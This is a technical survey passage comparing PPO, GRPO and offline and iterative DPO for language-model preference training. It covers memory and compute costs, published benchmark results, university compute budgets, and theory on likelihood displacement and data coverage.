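### Memory for an 8-billion-parameter model

A common setup stores 16 bytes for every parameter in training: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for the optimiser's two running averages. A frozen parameter needs only its 2-byte weight. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes up 128 GB in training and 16 GB when frozen.

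| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference model, reward model | 288 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 160 GB |
| GRPO with a program that checks answers | Policy | Reference model | 144 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 144 GB |
| DPO with reference scores computed beforehand | Policy | None | 128 GB |

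PPO needs twice as much memory as DPO, mostly because of the value model. DPO uses either 16 GB less memory than GRPO or the same amount. DPO can also train without keeping the reference model in memory, because the answers are fixed during each round and one pass beforehand can record their reference probabilities. Iterative DPO uses a reward model only between training runs.

The totals leave out all memory that grows with the batch size. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) notes that the scores a model computes for every token in its vocabulary can dominate memory use. For eight preference pairs with 1,000 tokens per answer and Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, one copy of these scores takes about 8 GB. Online methods also need another 16 GB for a copy of the policy to generate answers, plus working memory for each unfinished answer.

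These amounts matter because university researchers have few GPUs. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics and found that a typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Four 24 GB desktop cards hold 96 GB, too little for any method in the table. Four 48 GB workstation cards hold 192 GB, enough for DPO or GRPO but not for PPO. Four 80 GB A100s hold 320 GB, so PPO fits, but with only 8 GB per GPU left for everything else.

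Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) removes most of this difference. It freezes the model and trains only a small adapter. Switching the adapter off recovers the reference model, so DPO needs no second copy. An adapter with 1% of the model's parameters needs about 1.3 GB in training, so DPO takes about 17 GB in all. PPO can use the same frozen model for all four roles, with separate adapters for the policy, value and reward models, which takes about 19 GB. This is how the PPO runs in *A Long Way to Go* fitted on two GPUs. But LoRA does little to speed up generation, because the model still has to compute every token.

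The online method often still runs on more hardware. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a study of information extraction, used LoRA throughout and ran SFT and DPO on one H100 each but GRPO on four. It estimates that three epochs took 11.0 hours with SFT and 32.6 hours with DPO.

### Generation and total GPU-hours

OpenAI's 2022 work shows how much reinforcement learning can add to the cost of fine-tuning. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO took 60, about 12 times as much. (A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day at $10^{15}$ operations per second.)

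Iterative DPO can generate as many answers as GRPO and more than PPO. A round with 20,000 prompts and 16 answers per prompt produces 320,000 answers, the same number GRPO would generate for those prompts with groups of 16. PPO often samples only one answer per prompt, so it would generate 20,000.

Chen and colleagues' SPIN experiments provide rates for converting these numbers into GPU-hours. Over four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model generated 200,000 answers in just under six hours on eight A100s, or about 4,200 answers per GPU-hour. Training took another 30 hours and processed about 5,800 answers per GPU-hour, counting both answers in each pair and both epochs. The table applies these rates to 20,000 prompts.

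| Method | Answers generated | Answers processed in training | Generation | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, best and worst of 16, two epochs | 320,000 | 80,000 | 76 | 14 | 90 GPU-hours |
| GRPO, groups of 16, one epoch | 320,000 | 320,000 | 76 | 55 | 131 GPU-hours |
| GRPO, groups of 2, one epoch | 40,000 | 40,000 | 10 | 7 | 17 GPU-hours |

The estimates exclude scoring and apply to chat answers. Long mathematical solutions would take several times as many GPU-hours, while newer GPUs and software would take fewer. Generating answers takes most of the compute even in iterative DPO, which uses less than GRPO because it trains on two answers per prompt instead of all 16. Three rounds of iterative DPO would take about 270 GPU-hours, or nearly three days on four A100s. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that reserving an eight-A100 machine on Amazon's cloud for five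 years costs about $650,000, or $1.86 per GPU-hour. At that price, the three rounds would cost about $500.

The table makes GRPO look more efficient than it is, because it assumes that an online method generates answers as efficiently as a program that can process all the prompts in any order. Online generation can be much slower. Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs generated one answer to each of about 61,000 prompts, less than a fifth of the number in the DPO round above, yet took 60 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. Generation took more than 95% of that time.

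The small batches had made training slow. When Ivison and colleagues generated answers to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64, the run took 12 hours. The total number of answers, the number of updates and the size of each update stayed the same, but the policy was now updated eight times between rounds of generation. Its average score on their 11 benchmarks fell from 61.7 to 61.1. Generating four answers per prompt, in batches of 256 prompts, raised the score to 61.4 but took 32 hours.

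Shrinking GRPO's groups saves more than switching to DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends groups of 2 answers instead of 16 and reports no loss of accuracy on school mathematics, competition mathematics or code. It estimates that this makes training four to six times faster. Generation takes 60–80% of running time by its estimate, so cutting generation alone to an eighth would make training only about two to three times faster. The rest of the speedup must come from having fewer answers to train on.

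With two answers per prompt, GRPO is very close to online DPO, because both train the model on the contrast between a better answer and a worse one. The better answer gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, both advantages are zero and the prompt has no effect, just as DPO skips ties. Unlike DPO, GRPO does not weight pairs by the implicit reward margin.

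Small groups of answers waste more prompts when questions are hard. If the model solves a question 50% of the time, two answers include both a right and a wrong one 50% of the time, and four answers do 88% of the time. If it solves a question only 5% of the time, two answers include both less than 10% of the time, and 16 answers do 56% of the time. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) therefore varies the number of answers per prompt, because two to four are enough for some questions and more would waste computation.

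### Head-to-head results on chat and general benchmarks

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared PPO with offline and iterative DPO on dialogue, safety and code. They argued that a basic weakness of DPO is that it can favour answers unlike any in its preference data, because nothing in the data shows that those answers are bad. PPO is less prone to this because it samples such answers and a reward model scores them.

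On Anthropic's public dialogue data, a separate reward model gave the answers an average score of about 0.61 after offline DPO, 0.68 after iterative DPO and 0.72 after PPO. Iterative DPO closed more than half of the gap between offline DPO and PPO. On a safety dataset, both iterative DPO and PPO made nearly all answers safe, but the answers from iterative DPO were less helpful. The comparison favours PPO in one way, because the project included a study of which settings make PPO work best and gave DPO less attention.

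Ivison and colleagues found that PPO outperformed offline DPO by an average of 0.7 points, but they did not test iterative DPO. They used the same starting model, prompts and preference labels for both methods. The tuning was less equal, because they searched for a good KL coefficient for PPO but reused Zephyr's DPO settings after pilot experiments.

PPO used far more compute than DPO. On UltraFeedback, DPO took 9 hours, while PPO took about three days, plus 10 hours to train the reward model. PPO's advantage on this dataset disappeared when its training time was closer to DPO's. The 12-hour version of PPO, with eight updates between refreshes, scored 61.1 on average, almost the same as DPO's 61.0.

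Even PPO's full advantage is hard to distinguish from noise. The main PPO run on UltraFeedback scored 62.2, while another run that Ivison and colleagues describe as having the same setup scored 61.7. This half-point difference is nearly as large as PPO's average lead. The lead was bigger on AlpacaEval 2, at 3.4 points, but the reward model had learned from GPT-4's preferences, and a GPT-4 model also judged that test.

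PPO gained from two further changes that iterative DPO could also adopt, since it generates and scores new answers. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the overall average from 62.2 to 62.8 and accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 58%. Taking the training prompts from GSM8K's training set, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, raised GSM8K accuracy to 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT model. Offline DPO can't use either change, because it has no reward model and can't learn from prompts without labelled answers.

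### Results on code and mathematics

The gap between iterative DPO and PPO was much larger in Xu, Fu and colleagues' code experiments, where the reward came from running each program against test cases. A 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama solved about 44% of the introductory problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, after training with PPO, and about 34% after iterative DPO. On CodeContests, a set of harder competition problems, the model could write 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten. It solved 22.4% of the problems after PPO and about 3% after iterative DPO. AlphaCode, a 41-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, solved 16.4%.

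In these runs, PPO trained for 16 epochs and DPO for one, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from the algorithm. But given enough computation, PPO could learn difficult programming tasks on which the DPO loop largely failed.

Online-DPO-R1 is a closer comparison on mathematics. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) started it after DeepSeek-R1 showed that reinforcement learning with a simple answer checker could produce strong reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was already specialised in mathematics, with PPO and, separately, with iterative DPO on the best and worst of several answers. Both methods used rule-based rewards instead of a reward model. A third method, RAFT, applied SFT to the correct answers only.

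RLHFlow, the group's code project, published the results. The prompts came from the MATH benchmark's training set, NuminaMath or both, and the average covers five mathematics tests.

| Training | Prompts | AIME24 | MATH500 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.3 | 65.4 | 33.9 |
| RAFT | MATH and NuminaMath | 20.0 | 77.6 | 44.4 |
| Iterative DPO | MATH only | 26.7 | 72.2 | 44.1 |
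| Iterative DPO | MATH and NuminaMath | 26.7 | 76.8 | 47.0 |
| PPO | MATH only | 33.3 | 77.2 | 50.5 |
| PPO | MATH and NuminaMath | 43.3 | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| SFT | – | 20.0 | 73.2 | 44.4 |
| SFT, then iterative DPO | MATH and NuminaMath | 30.0 | 84.4 | 51.8 |

Iterative DPO recovered 73% of PPO's gain with the larger prompt set and 61% with MATH alone. These shares depend heavily on AIME24, which has only 30 problems. PPO solved five more of these than iterative DPO with the larger prompt set, which accounts for about two thirds of PPO's lead in the average score. Without AIME24, iterative DPO recovered 89% of the gain with the larger set and 65% with MATH alone. More prompts clearly helped DPO, but how close it came to PPO is uncertain.

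Iterative DPO matched PPO's average of 51.8 when it started from an SFT model, but the PPO runs all started from the base model, so the two results are not directly comparable. SFT alone had already raised the average by more than 10 points, so much of the available improvement was easy to get with this base model. Adding a likelihood term to the DPO loss did not help, as the average was 46.2 with the term and 47.0 without it.

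Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of reward for both algorithms, and their table allows comparisons on the same prompts, but it doesn't give the GPU-hours or the amount of tuning for each run. They concluded that PPO remained one of the most effective algorithms for this task, although they advertised reasoning without PPO's overhead in the project's title.

Tu and colleagues (2025) made a stronger claim for iterative DPO on the same base model. Even one round with coarsely filtered pairs improved mathematical reasoning considerably, especially for strong base models. They also ran a loop in which the policy and the reward model improved together over several rounds. Their final model, DPO-VP, was trained with simple answer checks instead of a reward model, and its average on five mathematics tests rose from 32.0 to 48.2. SimpleRL, a reinforcement-learning project that used 32 H100s,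 reached 48.8. DPO-VP achieved about 96% of SimpleRL's gain with far less hardware.

But different teams trained these two models, so their tuning and budgets differed along with the algorithm. Scores also vary between evaluations. On tests with the same names, Tu and colleagues measured the untrained model at 32.0 and RLHFlow at 33.9, so the 0.6-point difference between DPO-VP and SimpleRL is too small to rank them.

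Lanchantin and colleagues compared DPO and GRPO using the same model, prompts and rewards, and found that DPO did about as well on mathematics when they refreshed its answers often. This suggests that Online-DPO-R1 fell short at least partly because it waited a whole round between refreshes, and not only because of the DPO loss.

DPO can also outperform GRPO when the task is to choose between alternatives. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model wrote plans for a second system to carry out. Success on held-out instructions was 21% when the planner was trained with DPO and 18% with GRPO. The paper's explanation is that the planner only has to rank plans for the same instruction, which is what a preference pair records. However, 166 instructions remained unsolved with DPO and 175 with GRPO, and a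 difference of nine is weak evidence of a general advantage.

### University budgets and industry clusters

Supporters often present iterative DPO as a method that universities can afford, a claim that can be checked against surveys of researchers' hardware. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found that 62% of the language researchers who responded had fewer than eight GPUs. In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed people at 35 institutions. At the upper end, some could use four GPUs for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% of respondents had access to H100s, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% could not spread a job over several machines.

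The position of individual researchers has probably not changed much since, although there is no newer survey like it. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that accepted papers on large models used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) estimates that computing capacity grows by about 18% a year at US universities and 78% a year in industry. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) still relies on the 2024 figure of four GPUs, and adds that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024.

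The main experiments on preference training range from well within these budgets to far beyond them.

| Experiment | Run by | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Hugging Face | 16 GPUs for 2–4 hours |
| SPIN | University of California, Los Angeles | 8 A100s for about 36 hours |
| DPO against PPO (Ivison and colleagues) | Allen Institute for AI and University of Washington | TPU clusters of size 128 or 256, for up to 3 days |
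| SimpleRL | Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | 32 H100s |
| Refresh intervals (Lanchantin and colleagues) | Mostly Meta | 40 H200s |

SPIN was developed in academia, and its 288 GPU-hours would take three days on the typical researcher's four GPUs, if they were A100s. Zephyr came from a company, but a university group could repeat its preference training in less than a day. A shared machine with eight A100s is also within reach of many departments. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a US National Science Foundation workshop report, describes researchers who test ideas on a single 48 GB GPU and then move to a handful of such machines.

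University researchers don't always work with a university budget, however. SimpleRL was an academic project, but it used a cluster that few academics have. Ivison and colleagues worked at a non-profit institute and a university, but Google supplied their TPUs. Xu, Fu and colleagues came from Tsinghua University and a company, OpenPsi, and trained models of up to 34 billion parameters. The best evidence about how often to refresh the answers came from experiments on Meta's hardware. Universities could afford to run the cheap loops, but they usually needed an outside sponsor to measure carefully how much worse those loops perform than online training.

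The GPU-hours of the cheap projects also exclude work that others had already paid for, such as collecting UltraFeedback's ratings, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences and training the reward models. A university that had to do this work itself would spend much more.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Open work on reasoning moved to reinforcement learning within months of DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025. By May, *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reported that academic and open-source projects mostly used PPO and GRPO, despite their high cost and complicated software. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a broader shift away from preference optimisation and towards methods that have a model use more computation for reasoning.

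Open recipes continued to use DPO. Tülu 3 had set a pattern in late 2024 by running SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In this arrangement, DPO precedes online training instead of replacing it. DPO improves general chat behaviour at low cost, and the online stage concentrates on mathematics and following precise instructions.

A department with one good machine can now run GRPO. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) used a single node with eight H100s for its main experiments, which took a few hundred GPU-hours in total, including many variations. SPIN took about as many GPU-hours, on slower GPUs. The software has also become simpler. In TRL, Hugging Face's training library, a user can switch to groups of two answers per prompt by changing one number in a short script.

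When a program can check the answers, most of the original reason for using iterative DPO disappears. The program replaces the reward model, so GRPO needs no more memory for its models than DPO does, and small groups limit the computation needed for generation. Iterative DPO's remaining advantage is the convenience of never having to run generation and training together.

GRPO can also be run in rounds, so this advantage is not unique to iterative DPO. *SPOGW* (2025), which trains a model to design workflows for AI agents, collects all the answers and rewards before training starts, runs GRPO on the stored data, and then repeats the cycle with the updated model.

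Preference pairs are more clearly useful when no program can check the answer and a judge has to compare answers instead. Human or commercial judges are also easier to consult in large batches than at every update. Researchers are still developing such methods. For example, *Reasoning-Guided Exploration for Online DPO* extends reasoning training to general questions, using both the model's own assessment of its reasoning and a reward model's score for the answer.

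*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) continues the game-theoretic line of work, using 20,000 prompts per round and eight H100s, and reports costs more carefully than most earlier papers. Its method scored 57.9 on a reduced version of AlpacaEval 2, compared with 45.6 for a competing loop at a similar number of GPU-hours. The method also needed 320,000 pairwise judgments, compared with 600,000 for INPO, an earlier method. However, the paper's comparison covers only iterative preference methods. For chat, there is still no published comparison between a modern DPO loop and two-answer GRPO with the same reward model, prompts, tuning effort and GPU-hours.

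## What training on fixed answer pairs leaves uncorrected

In the refresh-interval experiments, offline DPO achieved at most about half of the gain from online training, even though the starting model had written all the answers. One likely reason is that each preference pair constrains only two answers, so the probabilities of all the others can change without affecting the loss.

### An example with three answers

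Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers: a good one (A), a bad one (B) and a worse one (C). The dataset records only that A beats B. The table shows the reference model and two policies that training might produce, with $\beta$ at 0.1.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| C takes over | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.474 |
| A takes over | 0.824 | 0.008 | 0.168 | 0.474 |

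In the second row, A is half as likely as before and the model nearly always gives the worst answer. The loss has still fallen by about a third, because B's probability fell much further than A's. The loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, which is 100 to 1 in both lower rows, so C's probability does not affect it.

The outcome depends on how the network generalises. If each answer had its own adjustable score, DPO would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged, which gives the third row. In a neural network, the same weights determine all three scores, so changing A's score also changes C's. If C's score relative to B's rises by about 1.26 units for every unit that A's does, training produces the second row instead.

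Fresh sampling can correct this. Eight answers sampled from the policy in the second row include both C and something better 57% of the time. A reliable ranker then marks C as the rejected answer, and the next update lowers its probability. But the correction has to come early, because once C's probability reaches 99.9%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain an alternative, and the usual loop skips prompts whose answers all tie.

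In the appendix to their DICE paper, Chen and colleagues argue more generally that the loss on a pair can approach zero just because the rejected answer's probability does, whatever happens to other bad answers. If a bad answer has a probability of at least $p$ and never appears in the dataset, training doesn't directly lower its probability, and the best answer's probability can't exceed $1-p$. On-policy sampling draws such answers in proportion to their probability, so it is most likely to find the ones that most limit the best answer. Eight samples would miss an answer with a probability of 1% about 92% of the time, but would miss one with a probability of 50% less than 1% of the time.

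The argument depends on the labels being correct and on training making a sampled bad answer very unlikely. Offline training also won't necessarily leave a bad answer with a high probability. B and C depend on the same weights, so lowering B's probability could also lower C's.

### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where the loss falls but the chosen answers become less likely on average. The paper calls this benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as another spelling of the same word, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

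In their simplest experiment, each run used DPO to train a model on one prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen and rejected answers were each a single token. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
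| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", other forms of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

Displacement was harmless when the two tokens had opposite meanings, but when their meanings were similar, probability often moved to tokens with the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make it say "Yes".

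The cause lies in how a model scores tokens. It summarises the text so far as a hidden vector $h$ and scores each token $z$ by the inner product of $h$ with that token's own vector $W_z$. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_c-W_r$, the difference between the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens, so the score of any token $z$ changes in proportion to

$$W_z\cdot(W_c-W_r)$$

If the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors, subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share. The remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token and may match an unrelated or opposite token more closely.

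For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the CHES score. With $H_c$ and $H_r$ as the sums of the hidden vectors over all positions in the chosen and rejected answers, it is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_c\cdot H_r-\|H_c\|^2$$

Identical answers score zero, and answers with unrelated vectors score far below zero. The derivation treats the hidden vectors as freely adjustable, which they aren't in a real network. Even so, the score identified which pairs in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm contributed most to displacement, while other similarity measures did not.

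The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this and worked better than adding a likelihood term to the loss.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several proposed causes besides similarity, including the initial SFT model, limited model capacity and a "squeezing effect". According to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), squeezing happens when training keeps pushing down an answer that is already very unlikely. Suppose that at some point in a rejected answer, the model gives the rejected token a probability of 1% and two alternatives 70% and 29%. Because the probabilities must add up to one, a gradient step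 that lowers the rejected token's score by 0.99 raises the alternatives' scores by 0.70 and 0.29. The odds of the 70% token against the 29% token grow by half, even though no preference label ranked it higher.

Most of this work concerns the loss, and some of it tries to repair offline training directly. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), for example, proposes a loss called SquaredPO and reports less over-optimisation than with DPO in tests on summaries of Reddit posts with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

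Fresh sampling doesn't prevent displacement within a round, and may even encourage it, because answers from one model tend to be alike. But the next round's samples can show where the probability went. Squeezing happens in reinforcement learning too. *SPS* (2026) describes how, once one answer dominates, further updates concentrate probability on it and reduce exploration.

### Coverage

Theorists describe what a dataset leaves out in terms of coverage. If $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the dataset's answers, it covers a policy $\pi$ when the ratio

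$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

is not too large. A ratio of 10 means that the policy writes no answer more than ten times as often as the data source did. In the three-answer example, the dataset never contains C, so the ratio is infinite for any policy that can write it.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to separate offline methods from online RLHF. It assumes the dataset's answers come from the reference model and distinguishes two conditions. Global coverage requires the ratio to stay within a limit $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ for every policy. Local coverage requires a limit $C_{\varepsilon}$ only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\varepsilon$.

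They prove that DPO can fail completely without global coverage, even if its implicit reward is almost exactly right on the answers in the data. The proof again uses three answers, but the reference model never produces the third. If the implicit reward is too low by a small amount $\delta$ on the other two, their probabilities add up to only $e^{-\delta/\beta}$, and the third answer gets the rest. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an error of only 0.01 gives the third answer a probability of 9.5%. Because the reference model gives it zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

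Xu, Fu and colleagues gave a similar counterexample earlier, but theirs allowed arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. The newer result shows that a policy can be bad even when its implicit reward is accurate, but not that training will produce such a policy. Real language models also give every answer some probability, so the infinite penalty is an idealisation.

When global coverage holds, DPO falls short of the best achievable objective by at most on the order of $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the average squared error of the implicit reward. The corresponding bound for online RLHF is $C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\epsilon}$, which is never larger and may be much smaller. Global coverage is very hard to satisfy for text because the reference model must give every answer a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$, and any single long answer is very unlikely.

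Online RLHF needs only local coverage because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, moving away from the reference model can gain at most $2R$ in reward. The best policy scores at least as high on the objective as the reference model, so its KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2R/\beta$. Offline DPO evaluates the policy only on answers in the dataset and has no such limit.

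Two details weaken the contrast. First, the argument assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded, but not that DPO's implicit reward is. Online RLHF would fail on the same example if the reward model could give the unseen answer an unlimited score. Song and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that practitioners routinely clip or normalise rewards. Second, the local limit can be huge. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the permitted divergence is 20, so a policy could always give an answer that the reference model writes once in 485 million attempts.

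### Using fresh answers without labels

Song and colleagues used their analysis to design HyPO, a hybrid method that trains on the original preference pairs with the DPO loss. At every update, it also samples new answers from the current policy to estimate and penalise the KL divergence. These answers don't need labels, so HyPO requires neither a reward model nor a value model.

The method was tested on summarisation with Pythia models and on chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where only the last four layers were trained. The summarisation figures are averages over three runs.

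| Test | Before | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1.4-billion-parameter model: win rate | – | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Summaries, 1.4-billion-parameter model: KL divergence | – | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Summaries, 2.8-billion-parameter model: win rate | – | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Summaries, 2.8-billion-parameter model: KL divergence | – | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 26.0% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
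| MT-Bench | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |

HyPO stayed much closer to the reference model and scored higher, though still below PPO on summarisation. Song and colleagues accept that their theory may not explain every benefit of online RLHF, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better. Experiments that isolate on-policy sampling also indicate that coverage alone is not enough to explain those benefits.

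The three-answer example shows that unlabelled samples can't replace labels. Of all policies that make A 100 times as likely as B, the one with the smallest KL divergence gives A about 30%, B almost nothing and C 70%. A KL penalty would therefore stop C from reaching 90%, but C would still be the most common answer, because only a label can show that C is bad.

Another option is to discourage every answer that the dataset lacks. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, add a term to the DPO loss that rewards the policy for keeping a chosen baseline distribution's answers likely:

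$$-\,\beta\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the source of the dataset's answers and $\eta$ sets the term's strength. The term closely resembles the likelihood term in some iterative recipes, and theorists call it pessimism because it treats unfamiliar answers as bad. It limits C, but it would also limit a new answer better than A.

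Unseen answers sometimes are better. Song and colleagues show this with three answers that lie along a line of features, with the middle one halfway between the others. The data cover only one end and the middle. If the middle answer beats the covered end, a linear model infers that the far end is better still. Training then lowers the probability of both answers in the data and raises that of the unseen one, which in this case is correct. (The paper prints the two reward coefficients in the wrong order, which would make a covered answer the best.)

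A simulation with 100 answers and 16 shared features gave the same result. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning lowered the probability of the chosen answers and raised that of the best answer, which was not in the data. When Song and colleagues removed the shared features, DPO still raised the average probability of unseen answers, but without any information to distinguish the good ones. A fall in the chosen answer's probability is therefore not a failure in itself.

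### How each round improves the next

Song and colleagues treat coverage as a fixed property of the data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies how coverage changes when each round samples from the latest policy. A first round of DPO brings the policy somewhat closer to the target $\pi^*$. The new policy then generates answers that better distinguish $\pi^*$ from similar policies, so the next round learns more from the same number of pairs. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

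They work with policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed list of $d$ features and only the weights $\theta$ change. Coverage here compares how much the features vary under the sampling policy and under the target. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage among policies whose weights lie within a distance $r$ of the target's. If the current policy is within $r_k$, a round with $n$ fresh pairs brings it within $r_{k+1}$, where, ignoring a logarithm,

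$$r_{k+1}^2=\frac{a}{n}\,C(r_k)$$

and $a$ collects the constants. $C(r)$ is never more than $e^{2r}$. The table uses this upper limit, a starting distance of 3 and $a/n=0.01$. The last column applies the same formula to an offline learner that keeps sampling from the initial policy and uses all its pairs at once.

| Rounds completed | On-policy distance | Coverage for the next round | Offline distance with as many pairs |
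|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 403 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 56 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 4.4 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 1.3 | 0.90 |

The offline learner would need about 315 batches of pairs to match the on-policy learner's result after five rounds, which uses only five batches. The on-policy learner gains little after the fourth round, because the number of pairs in each round then limits its precision. Each round must also have enough pairs to start the process. With a quarter as many, the guaranteed distance after the first round would be 4.0, which is worse than the starting point.

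Under the formal theorem, once $n$ exceeds a threshold proportional to $C(R)$, where $R$ is the starting distance, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor of about $R/\sqrt{n}$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the target, offline DPO needs at least on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C(R)\log(R/\varepsilon)$, apart from logarithmic factors. Poor initial coverage therefore multiplies the number of pairs offline DPO needs for a given precision, whereas on-policy training needs only a modest number of rounds to overcome it.

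These guarantees depend on strong assumptions:

- The target policy has the form above, so a weighted sum of known features describes the true reward.
- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward, and every round optimises the DPO loss fully.
- The target policy's answers vary in every feature direction.
- Coverage grows with distance in a sufficiently regular way.
- The coefficient $\beta$ is on the order of $1/R$, which keeps the true rewards bounded. Larger values add factors that grow exponentially.

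The threshold is also a practical limit, because $C(R)$ can grow exponentially with $R$. Online training still needs that many pairs in its first round, so the theorem offers little help if the initial model almost never writes anything useful. A more practical consequence is that, under a slightly stronger assumption about coverage, the most efficient schedule has large early rounds, smaller middle ones and a large final round, rather than the equal rounds in most recipes.

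Kim and colleagues also describe a sampler that removes the dependence on initial coverage and converges in two rounds. Half of its answers come from the current policy and half from a distribution designed in advance to vary all the features. Designing that distribution means solving an optimisation problem over the possible answers to every prompt, which seems impractical for ordinary text.

On-policy DPO beat offline DPO in the experiments, as the theory predicts, but the results don't support the size of the predicted gap. On summarisation with a Pythia model, offline DPO made five passes over the pairs from the first on-policy round. Its performance peaked early and then declined, while on-policy DPO kept improving for five rounds. For chat, Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with two answers per prompt and ArmoRM as the judge. The model's length-controlled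 win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three on-policy rounds. Three epochs of offline DPO raised it to 41.3%, which is 69% of the on-policy gain.

Replacing hard labels with the probabilities implied by ArmoRM's scores widened the gap between offline and on-policy training. Offline training then reached 36.5% and on-policy training 44.0%, so the offline share was only 37%. How much fresh answers help therefore depends considerably on the loss, and the coverage argument for DPO does not account for this.

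### Fresh answers and pushing down bad ones

Unlike SFT, online methods sample from the current policy and lower the probability of bad answers. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, varied these two properties separately. They call the second a negative gradient. DPO has a negative gradient even when it trains offline, while SFT on the best of several answers sampled from the current policy does not.

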